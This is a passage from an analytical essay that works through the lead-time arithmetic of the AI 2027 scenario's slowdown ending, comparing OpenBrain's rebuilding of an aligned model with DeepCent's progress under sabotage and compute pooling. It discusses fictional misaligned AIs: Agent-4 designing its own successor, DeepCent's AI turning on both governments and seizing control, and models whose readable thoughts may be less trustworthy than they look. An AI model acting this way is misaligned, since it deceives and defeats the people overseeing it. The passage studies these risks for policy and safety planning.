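A difference of ten days is well within the error of the inputs. The scenario dates events only to the month, so "three months" of rebuilding could easily be eleven or fifteen weeks. The budget also applies the full 25 percent slowdown from the first day, but in the story, sabotage slows DeepCent by only 10 percent in August. If the effect grows steadily to 25 percent in December, DeepCent needs about two and a half months and arrives two weeks before OpenBrain.

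The budget only shows who reaches Agent-4's level first. Even if OpenBrain does, DeepCent could have the better AI for much of the rebuilding. A company two months behind in October might be roughly where OpenBrain was in August, with a research multiplier of 25x, while Safer-1 starts at 20x. If so, OpenBrain falls slightly behind as soon as it shuts down Agent-4, rather than in December.

### How many months does pooling save?

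The three months of rebuilding already include help from the pooled chips. OpenBrain works for one month with its old compute and two months with 2.5 times as much. If research speed grows as compute to the power a (the compute exponent), OpenBrain does 2.5^a times as much research in each month with the pooled chips. With only its old compute, the same work would take 1 + 2 × 2.5^a months.

| Compute exponent | Rebuilding without pooling | Months saved by pooling | Lead needed without pooling |
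|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 months | 0.6 | 2.7 months |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.65 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The last column assumes that sabotage still slows DeepCent by 25 percent. For exponents between 0.3 and 0.65, the most plausible range, pooling saves three to seven weeks. Without pooling, DeepCent would reach Agent-4's level one to two months before OpenBrain instead of ten days.

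This calculation assumes the rebuilding takes a fixed amount of research and uses the same exponent throughout. The simplest version also holds the Safer models' multiplier constant, but the totals stay the same if the multiplier rises as the work advances, provided it depends only on how much of the work is done.

A bigger problem is that people spend part of the time reading the models' thoughts, which extra chips don't speed up. If reading took half of the two pooled months, the same work would take 3.6 months without pooling, instead of 4.2, at an exponent of 0.5, and pooling would save about half as much time.

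Without pooling, OpenBrain would also have to beat its nearest American rival, which is about three months behind and which the government isn't sabotaging. OpenBrain would need at least 3.6 months to finish Safer-2, so this rival could overtake it too.

### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the next table changes one of the story's figures. The margin is DeepCent's time minus OpenBrain's, so a negative margin means DeepCent arrives first. The pooling rows use an exponent of 0.5.

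| Change | DeepCent needs (months) | OpenBrain needs (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (L = 2, D = 3, s = 0.25) | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| No lead | 0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Six-month lead | 8.0 | 3.0 | +5.0 |
| Twelve-month lead | 16.0 | 3.0 | +13.0 |
| Rebuilding takes 6 months | 2.7 | 6.0 | −3.3 |
| Rebuilding takes 12 months | 2.7 | 12.0 | −9.3 |
| No sabotage | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Sabotage slows DeepCent by 40% | 3.3 | 3.0 | +0.3 |
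| No pooling | 2.7 | 4.2 | −1.5 |
| Pooling starts a month late | 2.7 | 3.4 | −0.7 |
| OpenBrain's share reaches only 35% | 2.7 | 3.4 | −0.7 |

The lead makes the most difference over these ranges, followed by the rebuilding time. Sabotage and pooling each change the result by less than a month and a half. They decide the outcome in the story only because the lead and the rebuilding time nearly cancel out.

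If sabotage slows DeepCent by 25 percent, each extra month of lead gives OpenBrain another month and ten days. With no lead, DeepCent is ahead as soon as OpenBrain gives up Agent-4, and only sabotage that stops DeepCent completely can prevent that.

The real American lead in late 2026, about six months, looks comfortable by comparison. But it would stay at six months only if Chinese developers went through the same acceleration as the Americans, six months later. That lead represents about nine months of ordinary research, which a Chinese developer could cover in eleven days if it stole a model that let it work 25 times faster and had the chips to run it. The leader would keep its lead only if it had moved much further ahead in the meantime.

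The table stops at a rebuilding time of twelve months, but nothing in the story rules out a longer one. OpenBrain finds Safer-2's training method by trial and error. If each round took ten days, the two months after Safer-1 would allow six rounds. If success took fifteen rounds, those two months would become five, the whole rebuilding would last six months, and DeepCent would win by more than three months.

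AIs also do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding at this stage. According to *AI 2027*, a few hundred top researchers would need many years without AI help. The three-month figure therefore depends on OpenBrain using Safer-1 for alignment research even though the model is misaligned. If Safer-1's readable thoughts were less trustworthy than they looked, people would have to redo much of its work.

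OpenBrain could also choose a much shorter delay. Its chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. This would bring D close to zero, and OpenBrain would not need its rivals' chips. But a short delay is worthwhile only if the resulting model is safe, and this plan would leave a hostile AI designing its own successor, as happens in the race ending.

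**Sabotage.** The committee members who oppose the slowdown think that sabotaging DeepCent enough to protect the lead would probably take military strikes. By the budget, slowing DeepCent by one third would be enough. American hacking achieves 40 percent in the story by February 2028, but OpenBrain needs the effect in October. Even at 40 percent, a two-month lead covers at most 3.3 months of rebuilding. Covering six months would require slowing DeepCent by 67 percent, and a year would require 83 percent.

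A month's delay in pooling compute sets OpenBrain back about eleven days, and so does getting only half of the extra compute. A war over Taiwan could delay pooling much longer, because the government and the companies would both have more urgent problems. Pooled compute that arrived after the rebuilding would not shorten it.

War could also bring the merger forward, if Washington pooled the remaining chips to make up for lost Taiwanese factories. OpenBrain would then already have its rivals' compute when it found out about Agent-4. It might have a longer lead by then, but it would have no second reserve of chips.

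Several of these numbers could change together. The table below gives the lead OpenBrain would need for different rebuilding times and degrees of sabotage.

| Rebuilding time | No sabotage | 25% slowdown | 40% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 2.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 4.2 months (no pooling, exponent 0.5) | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

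A six-month lead would be enough for up to six months of rebuilding, with or without sabotage. It would be enough even without pooling if the work was no harder than in the story. A year of rebuilding would need a lead of more than six months in every column.

### What if everything moves faster or slower?

If everything in the budget ran five times slower or faster, the range AI 2027 gives as plausible, the winner would stay the same. But negotiations, court cases and moves between datacentres wouldn't speed up or slow down as much as the research.

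At five times the speed, OpenBrain's lead would be 12 days, and sabotage would stretch it to 16. OpenBrain would need about 25 days to rebuild with its own chips. A merger that took a month would come too late to help.

At a fifth of the speed, the lead would be ten months and DeepCent would need 13.3 months to reach Agent-4's level. With an exponent of 0.5, OpenBrain would need almost 21 months using only its own chips, or 13.5 months if the pool were in place after one month. Pooling would therefore save seven months and bring the race back to a near tie. This makes pooling much more useful if AI research accelerates gradually, which would also give a government time to arrange it.

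### When would OpenBrain be unable to catch up?

Losing the lead for ten days wouldn't by itself lose OpenBrain the race, because it would still have five times DeepCent's compute. If both sides had equally good AI, this compute advantage would make OpenBrain 1.6 times as fast as DeepCent at an exponent of 0.3 and 2.2 times as fast at 0.5. OpenBrain would then make up the ten days in one to two weeks.

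DeepCent's better AI could let it improve faster still. With five times the compute, OpenBrain can keep pace only while DeepCent's multiplier is no more than 5^a times OpenBrain's, where a is the exponent on compute. This limit is 1.6 times if a is 0.3, 2.2 times if it is 0.5 and 2.8 times if it is 0.65. Above the limit, the gap widens every month.

Safer-2 has a multiplier of about 70x, so it could keep up with a DeepCent at up to 113x with an exponent of 0.3, 157x with 0.5 or 199x with 0.65. DeepCent-1 reaches 150x in February. If Safer-2 had arrived in February instead of January, OpenBrain would have kept falling behind at an exponent of 0.3, barely kept pace at 0.5 and caught up at 0.65. So one extra month of rebuilding could turn a near tie into a permanent loss.

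The conclusion is less severe if sabotage cuts DeepCent's 150x to 90x, because Safer-2 could then catch up at any of these exponents. A six-month rebuild would be much harder to recover from. Safer-2 would appear in April, when DeepCent is approaching superintelligence in the original story, and DeepCent would have had no close competitor to hold it back until then.

### How long can the slower path last?

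OpenBrain can draw on its lead for about 2.7 months before DeepCent catches up, but its compute advantage gives it extra research every month for as long as that advantage lasts.

From January onwards, OpenBrain has an aligned model about as good as DeepCent's. If the two models stayed equally good, OpenBrain could keep up while stopping its capability research for 38 percent of every month at an exponent of 0.3, 55 percent at 0.5 and 65 percent at 0.65. That leaves roughly 11 to 19 days a month for checking, reading and alignment work, with no fixed end date.

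OpenBrain would also want some margin, since matching DeepCent exactly would leave no room for a mistake. The allowance would also shrink if DeepCent got more chips or a better model. But the allowance is much larger than what pooling saves before January, so most of the pool's value for safety comes after parity.

In the story, OpenBrain hardly uses this allowance. Some of its alignment researchers beg for a delay in April 2028, when Safer-4 is about to design its successors, but "there is no more time". DeepCent's progress partly supports this. By June, DeepCent's new model is also superhuman at everything, so OpenBrain's lead in April was probably less than two months, and a month of extra checking would have used up at least half of it.

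The multipliers suggest a longer lead than the one OpenBrain spent on rebuilding. With February's figures, OpenBrain would gain about 1.2 months of DeepCent's progress every month at an exponent of 0.3, and two months at 0.5. Two months at those rates would give it a lead of 2.3 to 4 months by April. If extra compute added nothing, the lead would be about three weeks, which fits the story's ending better.

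The President's February decision to race for a decisive victory over China is another reason for the hurry. Because of it, OpenBrain no longer treats its lead as time to spend on safety. But Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that Safer-3 still sees some risk of losing control of later AIs and advises OpenBrain that going more cautiously could reduce it.

Military production adds to the pressure. OpenBrain first converts enough car factories to make perhaps 100,000 robots a month, and expects production of its new designs to reach a million a month by mid-2028. At that rate, a month's delay would matter to the generals. But OpenBrain could keep the factories running with designs from Safer-4 while it put off building anything smarter.

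A short delay might not satisfy the alignment team anyway. Each copy of Safer-4 works at forty times human speed, so it could do more than three years' work during one month of human checking. People could catch up only if OpenBrain stopped its AIs from advancing for much longer than a month while the checking went on.

### How much time do others want?

In October, OpenBrain does what Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls "burning a lead": a developer that is ahead slows down alone and uses the extra time for safety. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, points out that this gains no more time than the length of the lead. The lead may be short if everyone is racing, including those who want a lead so that they can burn it later.

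One careful company can burn a lead without anyone's agreement. For that reason, Carlsmith thinks burning a lead puts less pressure on a country to centralise its AI development than a collective slowdown would. Pooling makes a two-month lead go further, but OpenBrain loses both advantages, because it now needs the President, five rivals and their cloud providers to cooperate, and it ends up in charge of half the world's compute.

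Other writers have planned for longer periods. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out a plan for Magma, an imaginary AI developer, that runs until AIs replace its human researchers, the leading developers pause together, or Magma willingly lets a rival overtake it. The post gives more than four months as an example of a long coordinated pause. A company that paused alone for four months would need a three-month lead to avoid falling behind, even if its rival were slowed by 25 percent.

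No plausible lead is long enough to cover the ten-year delay that the AI Futures Project now recommends. If the leader slowed its rival by 40 percent, it would have to start six years ahead. With a two-month lead, it would need to slow its rival by more than 98 percent, and with a six-month lead, by 95 percent. Hacking can't slow a rival that much, so the recommended plan relies on a verified agreement with China.

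Cheating could still undo such an agreement. If DeepCent secretly kept 5 percent of its compute, it would erase a two-month lead in five months at an exponent of 0.3, or in fourteen months at 0.65. A six-month lead would last three times as long, but that is far less than ten years. The parties to a ten-year agreement would have to find hidden chips or keep the legal projects moving fast enough to stay ahead of any secret project.

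*AI 2027* relies on the second option. It assumes that small secret datacentres couldn't compete with large monitored ones, even if the large ones began with safer and less capable AIs. OpenBrain makes the same trade in November with a smaller compute advantage. A legal project with twenty times the compute could make up for a 3.5-fold capability penalty if the exponent were at least 0.42. With its fivefold advantage, OpenBrain would need an exponent of at least 0.78.

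Preparation could make any lead more useful. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post about the July 2026 letter on pacing AI research, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) distinguished slowing down now from preparing to do so later. Before the attack on Hugging Face, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because it was too early and the available tools were poor, but he would have supported moving resources into alignment and safety. By his count, about 4 percent of the staff at the companies he looked at had signed the letter, with more support among well-known researchers.

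His distinction matters a great deal for OpenBrain's budget because OpenBrain starts looking for a way to train an aligned, readable model only after it has caught Agent-4. If it had done a month of that work in advance, the rebuilding would have taken two months and OpenBrain would have stayed almost three weeks ahead of DeepCent. A month of preparation would help about as much as the whole pool does at an exponent of 0.5, and it doesn't require taking anyone's chips.

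### What would OpenBrain lose with its lead?

In the story, China wouldn't win even if DeepCent came first, though the committee members who want to keep going worry that it would. DeepCent's AI is misaligned and doesn't care about China, and it would eventually turn on both the Chinese and American governments and take control of both countries.

Humans would also lose control if OpenBrain raced ahead with Agent-4, since Agent-4 is misaligned too. If OpenBrain slows down and stays ahead, it gets an aligned AI, and if it falls behind, humans have no less control than they would have had with Agent-4. A larger lead makes the slowdown more likely to succeed, but slowing down is the better choice for human control even with a small lead.

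The committee can't know this in October, because the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. Someone could reasonably object that a failed slowdown is the worst outcome, because a careful developer gives up the chance to build defences before a careless one builds the dangerous AI anyway. Whether that objection holds depends on how much safer the slower path is and how likely it is to fail.

Carlsmith gives illustrative odds for a race between two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other country does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

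Suppose that switching to a safer design would reduce your own extinction risk from 50 percent to 30 percent, but might let the other country win. The switch would lower the total risk if the chance of losing the race was below two thirds. If the safer design reduced your risk only to 45 percent, the chance of losing would have to be below one third. These thresholds reflect only the risk of extinction, and a government that also cared about which country won would accept less risk of losing.

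Given the same odds, an agreement might be easier to keep than people expect. A country has a reason to rush if the other is going to rush, but if the other holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, so it has a reason to hold back too. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by rushing whatever the other did.

China's position in December 2027 looks more like a stag hunt, since its leaders want both sides to slow down. Carlsmith warns that a player who doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway, and by January the Chinese leadership has convinced itself that the problem has an easy solution.

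DeepCent's quick alignment method might also have worked. In that case, humans would have stayed in control even if the United States had lost the race, but the Chinese leadership would have had an obedient superintelligence and could have kept its power indefinitely. People who think this is nearly as bad as an AI takeover have more reason to worry about the lead than people who care mainly about extinction.

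If OpenBrain loses the race, the outcome also depends on how far behind it finishes. If it came a close second with an aligned AI, it might still protect most of what people care about. In the July 2028 deal, DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth and lets Safer-4 do almost anything it wants there. A stronger DeepCent-2 would demand more of space, but it might still agree to leave Earth safe for little in return, to avoid a destructive war. If it were so far ahead that it could disable Safer-4 without much damage, it would have no reason to bargain.

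Keeping the lead doesn't guarantee a good outcome for most people either. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The slowdown ending is less definite in the scenario itself, where the Oversight Committee might hand its control of the AIs to Congress and eventually the public, or might keep it for good. If the committee kept it, OpenBrain's lead would have preserved human control only for the committee's ten to twenty members.

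OpenBrain could make losing less dangerous by giving DeepCent the training method behind Safer-2. Carlsmith notes that a developer that drops out of the race can still share safety research with everyone else. The method might help DeepCent build stronger AIs, and Beijing might suspect a trick, as it does when the Americans ask for access to DeepCent-2's weights. But if DeepCent used the method and won, its AI might at least obey some human.
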